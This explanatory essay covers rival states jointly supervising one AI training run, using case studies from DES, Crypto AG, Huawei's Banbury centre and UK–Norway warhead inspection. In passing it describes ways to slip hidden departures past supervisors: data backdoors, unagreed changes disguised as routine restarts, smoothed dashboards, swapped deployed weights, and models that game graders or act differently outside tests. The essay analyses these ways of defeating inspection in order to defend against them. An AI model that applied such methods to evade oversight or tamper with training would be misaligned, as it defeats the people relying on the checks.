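# Asymmetric technical expertise between rivals co-supervising one AI training run

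## What is a jointly supervised training run, and what would each side have to judge?

In a joint training run, two or more rival parties train one AI model together, and each has the right to watch and check the work. Advocates see this as a way out of a race between two powers that each fear the other will reach a very capable AI first. The two could build a single system and share the result, and neither would have to take the other's word about what happens in a laboratory abroad. No rivals have ever done this, so the evidence on how it might go comes from related fields such as arms control, cryptography and AI model auditing.

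Being allowed to watch a training run is of little use to a side that can't interpret what it sees. Suppose one side has trained many large models and the other has trained few, and both see the same screens and files in the same control room. The stronger party (the side with more skill in training and examining AI models, whatever the size of its army or economy) can usually tell whether a fault is ordinary or suspicious, but the weaker party may have to ask the stronger one.

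### Why rivals might build one AI

The idea began with Wei Dai's *trade or merge?* (2008), a post to an internet mailing list that compared cooperation between two AIs to cooperation between two companies. Companies can trade, but then they have to haggle and enforce contracts, and they miss good deals because one side knows something the other doesn't. Or they can merge, but then the owners have to keep making sure that managers follow their wishes. Dai thought AIs could merge without this ongoing supervision. They would build a third AI whose goal is a weighted average of their own two goals, then hand it everything they own, leaving nobody to police. Each would need to check only during construction that the new AI will pursue the agreed goal, which Dai thought "much easier" than establishing what code an existing AI is running.

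Dai later called the technique "secure joint construction". It builds on Tim Freeman's proposal for how an AI could prove to a stranger what its source code is. The AI rebuilds itself from scratch while the stranger watches, then transfers its resources to the rebuilt copy. In the merger, both AIs watch the construction of a common successor and then transfer their resources to it.

Dai also sketched a toy version as a game. Each player submits a program to a construction service, which builds one machine for each distinct program it receives. Each player chooses whether to transfer its resources to the machine. Everyone still holding resources then plays a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by cheating whatever the other does, although both would prefer mutual cooperation to mutual cheating. Suppose both players submit the same program, "cooperate if everyone transferred,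 otherwise cheat". A player who doesn't transfer faces a machine that cheats, and ends up worse off than if it had transferred. So both transfer, and the machine cooperates on behalf of both. The same approach removes the worry about who hands over first, because the successor can protect whoever has already done so.

In *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab* (2025), the philosopher Simon Goldstein and the law professor Peter Salib reach a similar conclusion from the politics of arms races. They argue that the loser of an AI race might face an enemy with unassailable military dominance, so a country that sees itself falling behind has a reason to attack early. Disarmament, the nuclear remedy, fits AI badly because giving up frontier AI also means giving up the medicine and wealth a country expects from it, while giving up missiles frees money for other uses, such as schools.

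A developer can share software without losing the use of it, so the leader could end the race by giving its model away. But it might keep a better one at home. Goldstein and Salib therefore propose a joint laboratory that is the best in the world, so that whoever has its models is at the frontier. They imagine a merger of, say, OpenAI and the Chinese company DeepSeek, with money from both governments. The laboratory would train one base model and make two fine-tuned versions of it, one for each country's politics and values. The two countries would also split the computing power for running the models roughly equally, since a model is of little use to a country that can run only a few copies.

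A joint laboratory deals with the fear of a better model hidden elsewhere, as long as the laboratory stays ahead. It also creates a fear that doesn't arise with separate laboratories, that one partner has tampered with the model both will use. Goldstein and Salib offer no procedure for checking that.

Governments are far from supervising a training run together. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which was due to meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The experts interviewed in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* thought the two sides might set up a way to notify each other of dangerous incidents, but did not expect them to discuss technological cooperation. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, wanted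 to keep even access to American models off the agenda, and a joint run would require much more than access to a finished model. They also urged both countries to send real technical experts alongside senior officials, citing a 2024 meeting in Geneva that had stalled. Who can follow the discussion is therefore already a concern in talks much less ambitious than joint supervision of a training run.

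### The run, stage by stage

The parties would start from a training recipe, which is the agreed data, code, settings and order of steps that produce the model. A supervisor would have to judge something different at each stage.

Each side would first have to judge the training data. A large language model learns from trillions of tokens (words or fragments of words), which engineers collect, filter and mix in chosen proportions. Even a supervisor with all the files and filtering programs could not read all the text, because one person reading 250 words a minute, day and night, would need about 7,600 years for a trillion words. The supervisor therefore has to use samples and statistics to judge whether this is the collection the parties agreed on and whether it contains something small and harmful. The classic worry is a backdoor, a set of documents that teaches the model to behave differently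 whenever a certain phrase appears. The supervisor also has to judge the proportions, because a collection can lean towards one side's account of the world without containing any false documents.

The training code is far shorter, and a patient team could read every line of it, but a clever, untrusted author can often hide malicious behaviour in code that looks fine. *Constructability*, a post on the forum LessWrong, discusses plainly coded AI and cites the Underhanded C Contest, a competition to write programs that look innocent but misbehave. Because a tidy appearance is weak evidence of what code does, the supervisor must judge how the code, and any outside software it calls, will behave when it runs.

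Then comes pretraining, the long and expensive part. The model starts as a huge set of random numbers, its weights. At each step the computers take a batch of text, measure how badly the model predicts each next token (the loss), and shift every weight a little in the direction that reduces the loss. In its simplest form the rule is

new weights = old weights − learning rate × gradient of the loss on this batch

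where the gradient is the list of slopes showing how the loss changes with each weight, and the learning rate sets the size of the shift. Practical runs use more elaborate versions of the rule and apply it a very large number of times. On screen, a supervisor sees a falling curve, a stream of hardware logs and, every so often, a mess. Say the loss jumps in the middle of the night. The engineers propose to go back to the last good save, skip some of the data and carry on. This is a common repair. It is also a departure from the recipe, and anyone who wanted to slip in an unagreed change would describe it in much the same words. The supervisor has to accept or refuse while thousands of expensive chips stand idle.

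Those saves are checkpoints, copies of the weights at one moment of the run. Reading the file directly doesn't help a supervisor, since it holds billions of unlabelled numbers, but a supervisor can compute a digital fingerprint of the checkpoint, load it and put questions to it. The supervisor has to judge the checkpoint's provenance, the record that ties the weights to the recipe, to establish whether it came from the previous checkpoint by the agreed steps. The supervisor also has to judge whether the run should continue, given what the model can now do.

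Post-training covers the later stages, such as fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, that shape how a pretrained model behaves. This is the first point at which people can read the evidence, which includes example answers, instructions to the people or programs that grade the model's work, and transcripts of the model attempting tasks. But the judgement is also harder, because a reward that looks sensible can teach a model to please its grader and ignore the task. Someone also has to decide whom the model obeys. *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost*, a later essay on merging, observes that an AI that lets humans shut it down could seemingly not merge with one that doesn't accept shutdown in the same way. Two governments sharing one model would have to agree whose orders to stop it must follow.

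Goldstein and Salib's two national versions would both inherit anything someone has hidden in the common base model. If each country then does its post-training in private, neither knows how the other's version behaves, and joint supervision covers only the base model's training.

In evaluation, the parties test the model before anyone relies on it. A supervisor sees scores, transcripts and reports from people who tried to make the model misbehave. The supervisor has to decide whether the tests checked for the right problems and whether the model behaves the same way when it can't recognise a test. A clean report looks the same whether the tests were good or poor, so somebody must be able to judge the tests.

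The last stage is release, when the weights go to the machines that will run them. For a joint run, the supervisor must decide whether the model in the data centre is the model that both sides examined. In an exchange in *Proof of Collusion*, an AI shows you a cooperative program, proves things about it, says "this is my source code", and then runs something else, so the proofs are sound but don't apply to the program that is running. The fix suggested in that exchange involves secure hardware and audits of the chip factories. Release is also the last good moment to object, because after it each side has copies.

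### Access, skill and standing

An agreement can give a side access to a checkpoint, the ability to understand it, or the power to stop the run because of it, without providing the other two.

Access means that the supervisor can see the evidence, including files, logs and checkpoints, and can be in the room. Skill is the ability to form a judgement from that evidence. Standing is the power to act on the judgement, for instance by halting the run, demanding that a step be repeated or blocking release. An inspector who spots an odd restart but can only file a written objection next month has access and skill without standing. An inspector who has a veto but can't read the logs will probably either never use it or use it more or less at random, and a random veto is a serious matter for the other side when a run is this expensive. Policy writers make a similar distinction for governments overseeing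 their own companies. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, a list on the blog Noahpinion, has separate headings for transparency, the state's capacity to understand what it sees, and verification between distrustful parties.

Secure joint construction does well on access, since both AIs watch the whole build, and on standing, because neither hands over its resources until the build is finished. But it assumes skill. In the toy game, the service only has to check whether two programs match, which takes no expertise, but each player must already know what the common program will do. That is a reasonable assumption for a short program that the players wrote to be provable. But there is no general method for working out from a program's text how it will behave (Rice's theorem), so the two AIs would need to choose a design they can both reason about.

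With a neural network, they have no such choice. Its goals, if it has any, don't appear in the training code, and even the most skilled engineers can only partly trace how they emerge from the weights. A weaker form of Dai's comparison still holds, because someone who watched the run knows more than someone who receives a finished model from a stranger. But the observer knows only that the parties followed the training procedure, and must still judge what that procedure produces.

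*Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers* (Dai, 2008) makes a point about decision theory, but its example also shows that even the recipe for an AI can mislead. One AI wants at least 60% of the universe turned into paperclips, another wants at least 60% turned into staples, and neither places any value on a near miss. They consider building a successor that gives both goals equal weight, which sounds fair. Suppose, for illustration, that the successor would have a 55% chance of success if it pursued paperclips and a 45% chance if it pursued staples. It can't do both, so it maximises its expected score by pursuing paperclips every time, and the staple AI gets nothing. Dai's staple AI foresees this and refuses to merge. A less able one would have seen the equal weights and agreed, and watching the construction afterwards would not have revealed a breach, because the successor would have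 been built as agreed.

Goldstein and Salib assume that each side has expertise, because the laboratory they describe would hire the very best researchers from both countries. The shared staff would also give each side access to the training run. They don't specify who could halt a run.

The two teams may be equally good at engineering. A month earlier, Goldstein and Salib had argued in *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race* (2025) that the right response to recent Chinese advances was collaboration, citing DeepSeek's r1, which matched recent American models such as OpenAI's o1. But the lag between two countries' best models mostly measures skill at building them, which takes people who can keep thousands of chips working and a loss curve falling. Finding a fault that somebody else has hidden in a model is a different skill, and it takes people who design tests, look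 for structure inside the weights and think like a saboteur.

Skill in the second can also grow at its own pace. China's monthly output of papers on frontier AI safety rose by roughly 60% between June 2025 and April 2026, according to a Jewish World Review column citing the research group Concordia AI. Paper counts are a crude measure, and many of those papers may have little to do with auditing, but the increase suggests the field is still growing in a country whose engineers could already train competitive models. Such a party might easily handle the night-time loss spike but have no independent way to tell whether the evaluation report on the finished model was any good.

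## How does weaker expertise turn into dependence on the other side?

A novice supervisor can usually still read logs, run tests and raise objections, but their findings are less reliable than an expert's as evidence of whether anything is wrong. That difference is enough to make the novice begin to rely on the other side's engineers.

### An expert and a novice watch the same run

Suppose, using invented numbers, that there is a 10% chance the stronger party has hidden a departure from the training recipe. An expert and a novice each examine the same logs, checkpoints and test results, then either flag the run or report nothing wrong. The expert flags 80% of runs with a hidden departure and 5% of honest runs, while the novice flags 30% and 20%, respectively.

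In a thousand such runs, 100 with a departure and 900 without, the expert would raise 125 alarms, of which 80 would be right. An alarm therefore raises the expert's suspicion from 10% to 64%. The novice would raise 210 alarms, of which only 30 would be right, so an alarm raises the novice's suspicion from 10% to about 14%. A clean report also changes the expert's suspicion more. The expert would pass 875 runs and miss 20 departures, which leaves a suspicion of 2.3%. The novice would pass 790 and miss 70, which leaves 8.9%.

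The novice can therefore neither relax after a clean report nor accuse anyone after an alarm. Suppose the weaker party would halt the run if it thought the chance of tampering was above one in three. It would halt after an expert's alarm but not after a novice's, so if it had only novices, it would do the same thing whatever they found. A novice's inspection can change the decision only if the party's threshold is between 8.9% and 14%, while an expert's can change it if the threshold is anywhere between 2.3% and 64%.

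Could the novice make up for this by looking more often? Each result changes the odds of tampering by a fixed factor:

new odds = old odds × (how often tampered runs give this result ÷ how often honest runs do)

An alarm from the expert multiplies the odds of a fault by 16 (80 ÷ 5), and one from the novice multiplies them by 1.5 (30 ÷ 20). The novice would therefore need seven alarms in a row to match one from the expert, and twelve clean reports to match one of the expert's. These counts assume that the checks are independent, which they mostly aren't. A novice who has never heard of a certain kind of fault will miss it every time, and so will a colleague with the same training.

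An honest stronger party also loses, because it has no way to clear its name. A dishonest one gains, because it has a 70% chance of getting past the novice and, if the novice does raise an alarm, it can truthfully point out that six in seven of the novice's alarms are false. The starting figure of 10% therefore depends on who is watching, and a party that knows its own supervisors are weak has reason to start higher.

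### From asking for help to relying on it

The obvious next step for a supervisor whose alarm is probably false is to ask the people who would know. The engineers might, for example, blame the night-time loss spike on a bad batch of data and produce the batch. They may well be right, but a saboteur would have a batch ready too. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the engineers can explain away 95% of the novice's alarms in honest runs and 90% in tampered ones. A convincing explanation should then lower the novice's suspicion only slightly, from 14.3% to 13.6%.

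A meeting in which a competent and patient person answers every question will probably seem to establish more than it does. The weaker party may leave with more trust in the other side's intentions and mistake that trust for confidence, which would have to rest on evidence the weaker party could check for itself.

Tools come next. Raw logs are unwieldy, and the stronger party already has dashboards that turn them into readable charts and test suites that turn a checkpoint into a page of scores. Whoever writes a dashboard chooses what to plot, how much to smooth the curves and when to show a warning. A heavily smoothed loss curve can hide a short departure without containing a single false number. The weaker party could write its own tools, but at first they would often disagree with the other side's, usually because of bugs in the new ones. Each such bug is an argument for going back to the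 dashboard that works. (Inspectors in the UK–Norway exercises on dismantling nuclear warheads had a similar problem with measuring equipment.)

The weaker party also has to decide what to look for, and the stronger party, having trained more large models, has the better list of what goes wrong in large training runs. That list might be honest and cover ordinary faults very well, but a sufficiently skilled party can hide things in a model that a supervisor following a standard list would not find. A supervisor who relies on the list also has no particular reason to suspect that something is missing from it.

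Time pressure also pushes the weaker side to defer. Halts are expensive, and both sides remember how the last few objections turned out. After several unnecessary halts, the weaker side's government may tell its supervisor to be more careful about raising alarms. Deferring is then a reasonable response to a poor record. The supervisor might defer at first on restarts at three in the morning, and later on whether a checkpoint is fit to continue from.

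This dependence can develop without bad faith. An honest stronger party would offer the explanations, dashboards and lists as help, and might take offence at a refusal. But the weaker party's several sources of reassurance all come from the people it is supposed to be watching. If it signs a report that the run was clean, it is largely endorsing the other side's account. Its staff also don't learn much during the run, because they spend it reading the other side's charts.

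Governments and companies have had to judge technology from roughly this position before. Three cases show different parts of the problem: a cipher whose design everyone could read, machines that customers could take apart, and telecoms equipment whose source code skilled inspectors could examine.

### The DES cipher

In the early 1970s the US National Bureau of Standards (NBS) wanted a public cipher to protect unclassified government data, but it had almost nobody who could judge the candidates. According to a background paper for its 1976 workshop, there were fewer than 50 cryptographic researchers outside the National Security Agency (NSA), the US codebreaking agency, and only elementary textbooks and four or five colleges with relevant courses (reproduced in Branstad, Gait and Katzke, 1977, *Report of the Workshop on Cryptography in Support of Computer Security*). NBS therefore asked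 the NSA to evaluate the submissions, although Martin Hellman, a Stanford cryptographer at the workshop, thought the agency had an interest in imposing a weak cipher.

The winner was an IBM design that became the Data Encryption Standard, or DES. It scrambles a 64-bit block of data in sixteen rounds under the control of a 56-bit key. In each round, eight lookup tables called S-boxes each turn six bits into four. *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* (Coppersmith, 1994), an account by one of the IBM designers, explains that the S-boxes are the only nonlinear part of the cipher. If they were linear, breaking DES would be trivial. NBS published every entry in the tables, but IBM did not publish its reasons for choosing them.

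The 42 people at the workshop soon confirmed that the tables were not random. IBM's Walt Tuchman told them that the structure made the cipher stronger and that 17 person-years of analysis had turned up no shortcut for breaking it. But the NSA had asked IBM not to reveal the design principles, or even the details of the failed attacks. John Scantlin, whose company Lexar was considering DES for large money transfers, described having access without skill: "We feel we know how the algorithm works, but not why it works."

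Lexar's analysis had found a minor weakness, which halved the work of a brute-force search, and the company had grown more uneasy as the analysis went on. Another participant could find no flaw in the S-box tables but thought their structure resembled one that might hide a trap door, a secret weakness for the designer's benefit. An NBS official replied that if something was wrong with the S-boxes, the critics should say what it was, which put the burden of proof on the people least able to meet it.

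The participants argued much more productively about the length of the key. A 56-bit key has 2^56 possible values, about 72 quadrillion, and anyone can estimate the cost of building a machine that tries them all. Estimates at the workshop ranged from $20 million to $200 million, and participants could challenge each other's assumptions about chip prices and development costs. Nobody outside the small circle of insiders could do anything similar for the S-boxes.

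Branstad and colleagues recorded that most participants eventually accepted the designer's word that the structure was there to strengthen the cipher. They agreed that NBS should adopt DES while work on its strength continued. Time pressure also favoured adoption. One participant argued against delaying a useful standard, and an NBS official passed on Motorola's estimate that making its chip 10% more complex would delay it by about two years. Companies choosing a cipher for themselves were hardly better able to judge its strength. The trade newsletter EDP Analyzer (1978) told its readers that an organisation generally had no good way to determine the strength of an encryption method with its own resources.

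The tables remained a puzzle until outsiders rediscovered a technique that the designers already had. The Israeli cryptographers Eli Biham and Adi Shamir began work on it in 1988 and named it differential cryptanalysis. An attacker encrypts pairs of messages that differ in a chosen way. Comparing the two messages' inputs to an S-box cancels out the unknown key and leaves only the difference between the messages. For some tables, certain input differences lead to certain output differences unusually often. The attacker can work out the key by following a likely pattern of differences through the rounds over a huge number of pairs.

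IBM's team knew about this attack by 1974 and chose the S-boxes to resist it, as Coppersmith disclosed once the method was public. An S-box has 32 possible input pairs for any given input difference, and the designers required that no more than eight of them produce the same output difference. Each S-box that a pattern passes through therefore cuts its chance of surviving to a quarter or less of what it was, and other design rules forced any pattern to pass through many S-boxes. As a result, the attack on DES needs about 160 trillion chosen messages, which makes it impractical. After discussions with the NSA, IBM kept its reasons secret because they would have revealed a technique that works against many other ciphers. Biham and Shamir, in *Differential Cryptanalysis of the Data Encryption Standard*, say the silence lasted 18 years.

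So the regularity that looked like a trap door was a defence. Some sceptics in 1976 wanted randomly generated S-boxes, which would probably have made DES weaker, because random tables would have met IBM's conditions only by chance. A party with less expertise could do the same kind of damage by insisting on changing whatever looks odd to it in a training recipe.

The people who accepted DES in 1976 trusted its designers, and the designers deserved that trust. But that doesn't mean they judged well, because they had no evidence that would have been different if the tables had contained a trap door.

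They also could not establish who had designed what. Tuchman told the workshop that the published algorithm was exactly what IBM had submitted. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Unclassified Summary* (1978) concluded that the NSA had not tampered with the design, but had persuaded IBM that a shorter key was enough and had "indirectly assisted" with the S-boxes, eight small tables in the cipher. In Route Fifty's *NSA reveals its secret* (2011), Dickie George, an NSA official who had served on one of the evaluation teams, said, "We had to change the S-boxes", and added that the changes made the cipher stronger. These accounts of where the S-boxes came from are hard to reconcile.

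A training run would be harder for outsiders to study than DES was, and they would have less time. DES was short, public and fixed, so mathematicians around the world could attack the same design for as long as they liked. A model has a vast number of weights that change at every step, and the parties would want to use the finished model soon after the run. The incentives might also be worse. The NSA knew that American banks and the American government would rely on DES, and George said this gave it a reason to make the cipher as good as advertised. Both parties to a joint run would use the shared model too, but that would only discourage faults that hurt them both.

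George also credited DES with creating the civilian cryptographic community that ended the NSA's near-monopoly. The agency had decided not to submit its own cipher because it expected people to have little trust in it. The standards body ISO later bore this out by refusing two NSA ciphers.

### Crypto AG

Crypto AG, a Swiss company, sold cipher machines to more than 120 countries. In 1970 the CIA and its West German counterpart, the BND, secretly bought the company and arranged for many of the machines to use ciphers that American and German codebreakers could read. The BND left in the early 1990s, and the CIA stayed on until 2018. Greg Miller reported this in the Washington Post in *The intelligence coup of the century* (2020), using a classified CIA history.

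The buyers had the machines in their own embassies and ministries, where they could open them and confirm every day that a message encrypted at one end came out correctly at the other. But a weak cipher passes that test too. To find the fault, a buyer needed someone who could attack the cipher mathematically, and a state with many such people had less need to buy its ciphers from a Swiss company. The Soviet Union and China never bought from Crypto AG, but Miller attributes this to their suspicion of the company's Western ties, so their absence is only weak evidence about the value of skill.

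Better evidence comes from inside the company. According to Miller, NSA officials worried when Crypto AG hired Mengia Caflisch, a gifted electrical engineer, because they thought she was too bright not to notice what was going on. She and her colleagues did find weaknesses. Most of the staff did not know who really owned the company, so buyers who questioned an honest employee could have received an assurance that was sincere but useless.

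Argentina came close to catching the fraud. After the Falklands War of 1982, its officials suspected that their Crypto machines had exposed their messages to the British. The company sent Kjell-Ove Widman, a Swedish mathematician who secretly worked with the CIA. He told them that the NSA had probably cracked an old speech scrambler, but that their main cipher machine was unbreakable. Admitting the smaller fault made his answer more persuasive, and the Argentines went on buying. Their suspicion was correct, but they couldn't investigate it themselves, so they took it to the seller.

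The customers believed they were dealing with a commercial firm from a neutral country, whereas the parties to a joint training run would know from the start that they were rivals. That knowledge should make the weaker party more careful about the stronger party's tools, but it offers less protection against a monitoring tool from a supposedly neutral supplier. In 2020 a Swiss parliamentary inquiry found that Switzerland's intelligence service had known since 1993 that foreign agencies were behind the company, and the Swiss authorities had evidently not told the customers.

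### The Huawei centre

Britain tried something much closer to joint supervision. The Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre opened in Banbury in 2010 to examine the Chinese company's equipment for British telephone and internet networks. Huawei owned the centre, but the staff needed the same security clearance as British intelligence officers, and the government's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) directed the technical work. The head of the NCSC chaired an oversight board, with a Huawei executive as deputy chair. Ernst & Young checked each year that the centre could operate independently of Huawei's headquarters.

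The inspectors had Huawei's source code on site. The centre had 38 staff by the end of 2018 and completed 39 evaluations of single products and three of whole network set-ups that year, according to the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2019* (2019). The board later called the centre's expertise "world class". The case is therefore a test of what skilled inspectors can achieve with access.

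The HCSEC Oversight Board concluded in its *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre Oversight Board 2016 Annual Report* (2016) that the centre had provided assurance that any risks to national security from Huawei's role in critical networks "have been sufficiently mitigated". Two years later the board could give "only limited assurance" on the same question. It explained in its *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre Oversight Board 2017 Annual Report*, which covers 2017–18, that the inspection system had exposed the new concerns by working properly. Less able inspectors might have missed them and gone on issuing clean reports.

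Most of what they found was bad engineering, including individual vulnerabilities and deeper problems in how Huawei designed and built its software. Li and Soo reported in the South China Morning Post that the 2019 findings ruled out interference by the Chinese state as the cause of those defects. The findings were reassuring about the known defects, but they were little evidence of what else might be in the code, and poor engineering makes that harder to establish.

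In the invented example, suppose the run is so untidy that the expert now raises an alarm on half of the honest runs, while still catching 80% of the hidden departures. The probability of a hidden departure after an alarm then falls from 64% to 15%, about where it was for the novice. Accidental faults make deliberate ones harder to detect, and no amount of skill in the inspector fully compensates. A stronger party could therefore make its partner's job nearly impossible just by being careless. This suggests that the weaker party in a joint training run should care a great deal about how orderly the run is, including how many unexplained restarts, last-minute patches and steps that the engineers can't repeat it contains.

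It was also unclear whether the source code inspected in Banbury was the code running in the networks. Confirming this requires binary equivalence, meaning that the deployed software is exactly what the inspected source code produces. Without it, the inspectors might be studying the wrong program, just as inspectors of an AI model might examine a different model from the one in the data centre. The *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2021* reported progress on binary equivalence and other specific faults, but no overall improvement in the quality of Huawei's engineering during 2020.

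Britain could interpret the evidence without Huawei but depended on the company to repair the product. In 2019 the board saw no material progress on the previous year's problems and judged Huawei's proposed remedies inadequate. The board's role was to advise the National Security Adviser. A supervisor in a joint run would be in the same position if it had the expertise to identify a fault but lacked the authority to order a repair and had no engineers of its own to make one.

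The centre was also not fully independent of the company. The auditors were broadly satisfied, but in 2020 a contractual matter limited the NCSC's freedom to choose which products the centre would analyse. The members objected that no contract or negotiation should constrain that choice. A company that can influence what inspectors examine may not need to hide anything from them. The public can no longer follow the work through annual reports. According to Total Telecom's *Concerns raised over government transparency relating to Huawei*, the government has published none since 2021.

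In some ways the Banbury inspectors had an easier task than supervisors of a training run would have. They inspected source code, which, unlike weights, is written for people to read. The NCSC wanted the centre to evaluate every relevant product at least every two years, so inspectors could catch in the next evaluation what they had missed in the last, and Huawei could send out a patch. A training run happens only once, and if the parties copy and use the finished model, a fault that the supervisors discover two years later could have been causing harm all that time.

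## What did the UK and Norway learn about inspection between unequal parties?

The Huawei inspectors had the skills their job required. In 2007 Britain began an experiment with Norway in which some of the inspectors could not know enough, because the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) forbade them to learn how a nuclear warhead works. Under the treaty, Britain may not help a country without nuclear weapons to make them, and Norway may not accept such help. The two governments wanted to find out whether Norwegians could still check that a nuclear power was really dismantling a warhead.

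According to *The United Kingdom-Norway initiative* (2010), a paper the two countries wrote for an NPT conference, no nuclear-armed state had worked on this with an unarmed one before. Scientists from the Atomic Weapons Establishment, which makes Britain's warheads, worked with four Norwegian laboratories, while VERTIC, a non-governmental research group, observed.

### The exercises of 2008 and 2009

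The planners invented a treaty between two fictional countries, Torland and Luvania. Torland has ten nuclear bombs, called Odin, and promises to dismantle them. It invites Luvania, which has no nuclear weapons, to follow one bomb through the process. Britain and Norway swapped their real roles to reduce the risk of leaking a secret. Norway played nuclear-armed Torland in a mock weapons laboratory on its own soil, Britain supplied the inspectors, and radioactive cobalt stood in for the bomb's plutonium. The inspectors made a first visit in December 2008 and returned in June 2009 to monitor the dismantling.

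Torland ran the visits under managed access, rules and precautions that let outsiders into a secret site without revealing its secrets. Guards escorted the inspectors and took away their phones and watches. Covers hid sensitive equipment. The inspectors wrote in numbered notepads, which the hosts collected and read. Torland also supplied every instrument in the secure area, and its own staff took the measurements while the inspectors watched.

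A seal that the host supplies is poor protection against the host, who may have a spare. So the inspectors mixed glitter into glue and put some on each seal shortly before use. The flecks set in a random pattern that is very hard to copy. The inspectors photographed the pattern and photographed it again later. Then, in a room outside the secure area, they used their own software to flick between the two pictures and look for changes, which someone can do without knowing anything about bombs.

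At the end the inspectors reported high confidence that the declared bomb had gone through the declared process. That confidence may not have been justified. Some seals had begun to peel off the painted walls, and the covers over the dismantling tools could have hidden a second container. The players pretended that the host's instruments had been authenticated, but nobody had established that they did what the parties had agreed and nothing else. The participants also identified several points at which Torland could have diverted material or faked a result.

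In 2010, Norway and the United Kingdom acknowledged "obvious weaknesses" but still recorded high confidence on both sides. The inspectors based their confidence partly on the "exemplary" cooperation of the host, Torland, although a cheating host would also want to seem helpful.

The inspectors could follow a box from start to finish, but they could not establish that it held an Odin bomb in the first place, and better seals would not have helped. Arms controllers call this the initialisation problem. Torland handed over some edited documents about the bomb's history, but they had limited value without measurements to back them up. *The Disarmament Laboratory* (Plant, 2019) describes an American research project of 1963–67 that had already run into the same problem. The project's researchers concluded that inspectors would almost certainly have to learn something about a weapon's design before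 they could be confident that it was genuine.

### The visit of 2010

For the third exercise, in December 2010, the planners matched the roles to the countries' real nuclear status and made the host difficult. Britain played Torland, the host, at an Atomic Weapons Establishment site, in a low-security building that staff had fitted out to resemble part of a weapons complex. The Norwegian inspectors had experience of chemical weapons inspections, nuclear safeguards or the earlier exercises. According to *The United Kingdom - Norway Initiative*, the planners described the hosts as inexperienced with inspectors, concerned with security above all, and inclined to respond to requests but volunteer nothing.

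On the first day, the Norwegians asked for building plans to look for routes someone might use to smuggle bomb material out. Torland refused because the layout was part of its security. It also refused to explain how the bomb containers were built, describe how it moved the bombs, or let anyone take a GPS reading.

Some of the trouble came from misunderstood terms. The inspectors had misunderstood the purpose of the "storage/receipt facility", which Torland had set aside for inspections, not long-term storage. Torland then limited each visit to the facility to 75 minutes and four inspectors. The Norwegians took "facility" to mean the room with the container in it, while the hosts meant the whole building, including the area where everyone had to change into protective clothing. Changing took up a good part of the visit.

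Inside, the inspectors had to keep to marked walkways and stay away from the walls. Torland's staff applied the seals to the container and then let one inspector walk up and check them. As their one protection, the Norwegians had negotiated the right to pick seals at random from Torland's supply and take some away to pull apart. But both sides lost sight of the remaining seals at points on the way to the container.

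The inspectors left without identifying possible smuggling routes or learning how the building fitted into the dismantling process. Because they didn't know how the container was built, they could not judge how well a seal or a radiation detector would work on it. They also could not rule out that Torland might fool the detector. In one official account, the UK-Norway Initiative concluded that the inspectors had completed the visit's objectives, although with little confidence in the results. A second official account, Norway and the United Kingdom's *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015), acknowledged that the team had not developed a suitable inspection strategy. Both statements can be true because the inspectors' task was only to consider a strategy.

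Inspectors' confidence fell a long way after 2009, when both the hosts' attitude and the inspecting team changed. The planners attributed the fall to the hosts' attitude and concluded that a cooperative host makes inspectors more confident. But they had also replaced a team from a country that builds warheads with one from a country that doesn't, and with so few exercises, nobody can separate the two effects. The change of inspectors probably caused at least some of the fall, because the review afterwards noted how hard it was for people from a non-nuclear state to inspect such an unfamiliar place.

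Norwegian participants told Plant that the visit was a turning point, because they came to see that the security concerns their British colleagues kept raising were genuine. A weaker party often can't tell a real reason for refusal from an excuse. In a joint training run, the stronger party might keep part of its software closed on the grounds that the same software runs military systems, and the weaker party would have to decide whether to believe that. The visit helped the Norwegians decide, and the weaker party in a training run might not get similar help. But the visit showed the Norwegians Britain's own reconstruction of British security.

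Norway and the United Kingdom concluded in 2015 that a helpful host makes inspection easier, but that only agreed and unambiguous procedures protect either side if the other's behaviour changes. For a training run, the equivalent would be a tedious list of definitions. A right to inspect "every restart", for example, is worth little if the engineers regard going back a few hundred steps as routine maintenance rather than a restart.

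### An instrument that gives one answer

The other half of the project was a measuring instrument. Inspectors want to know whether a sealed container holds the kind of plutonium used in weapons, but a full measurement could reveal secrets about the bomb. An information barrier is a device or procedure that takes the measurement and releases only an agreed answer.

Plutonium gives off gamma rays, and each of its isotopes (atoms of the same element with different weights) does so at characteristic energies. In the British–Norwegian instrument, a detector outside the container picks up the rays. An electronic unit records their energies and works out from the pattern how much plutonium-239 the sample contains relative to plutonium-240. Weapons-grade plutonium consists mostly of the first. The unit then makes a single comparison:

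pass if (plutonium-239 ÷ plutonium-240) > agreed threshold

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the threshold is 10. A container with a ratio of 12 and another with a ratio of 30 would both pass, and the inspectors could not tell them apart. The host keeps the exact ratio secret, and the inspectors learn what the treaty entitles them to know. The simpler prototypes in the 2009 exercise tested for cobalt, showed a green or red light, and deleted their data immediately after.

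Plant thought the main problem was building equipment that both sides could trust, rather than detecting the plutonium. An information barrier discards the evidence that would reveal a fault in it, so an inspector looking at the unit's light would not know if someone had wired it to show green every time.

The host, in turn, worries that the inspectors may have hidden a recorder inside the instrument. In *Authentication and Certification Approaches for Information Barriers*, prepared for a Norwegian study group, Tolk (2007) wrote that the inspectors need to know that the result is authentic and the host needs to know that no secret gets out. Neither side can therefore simply bring its own instrument.

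The UK and Norway designed the measuring equipment together, and each built a prototype from the agreed design. They used ordinary commercial components, which made unauthorised changes easier to look for. The equipment was modular, so inspectors could ask the host to swap a module and then take the removed one away to examine. After a measurement, inspectors could examine every module except the one that had processed the secret data.

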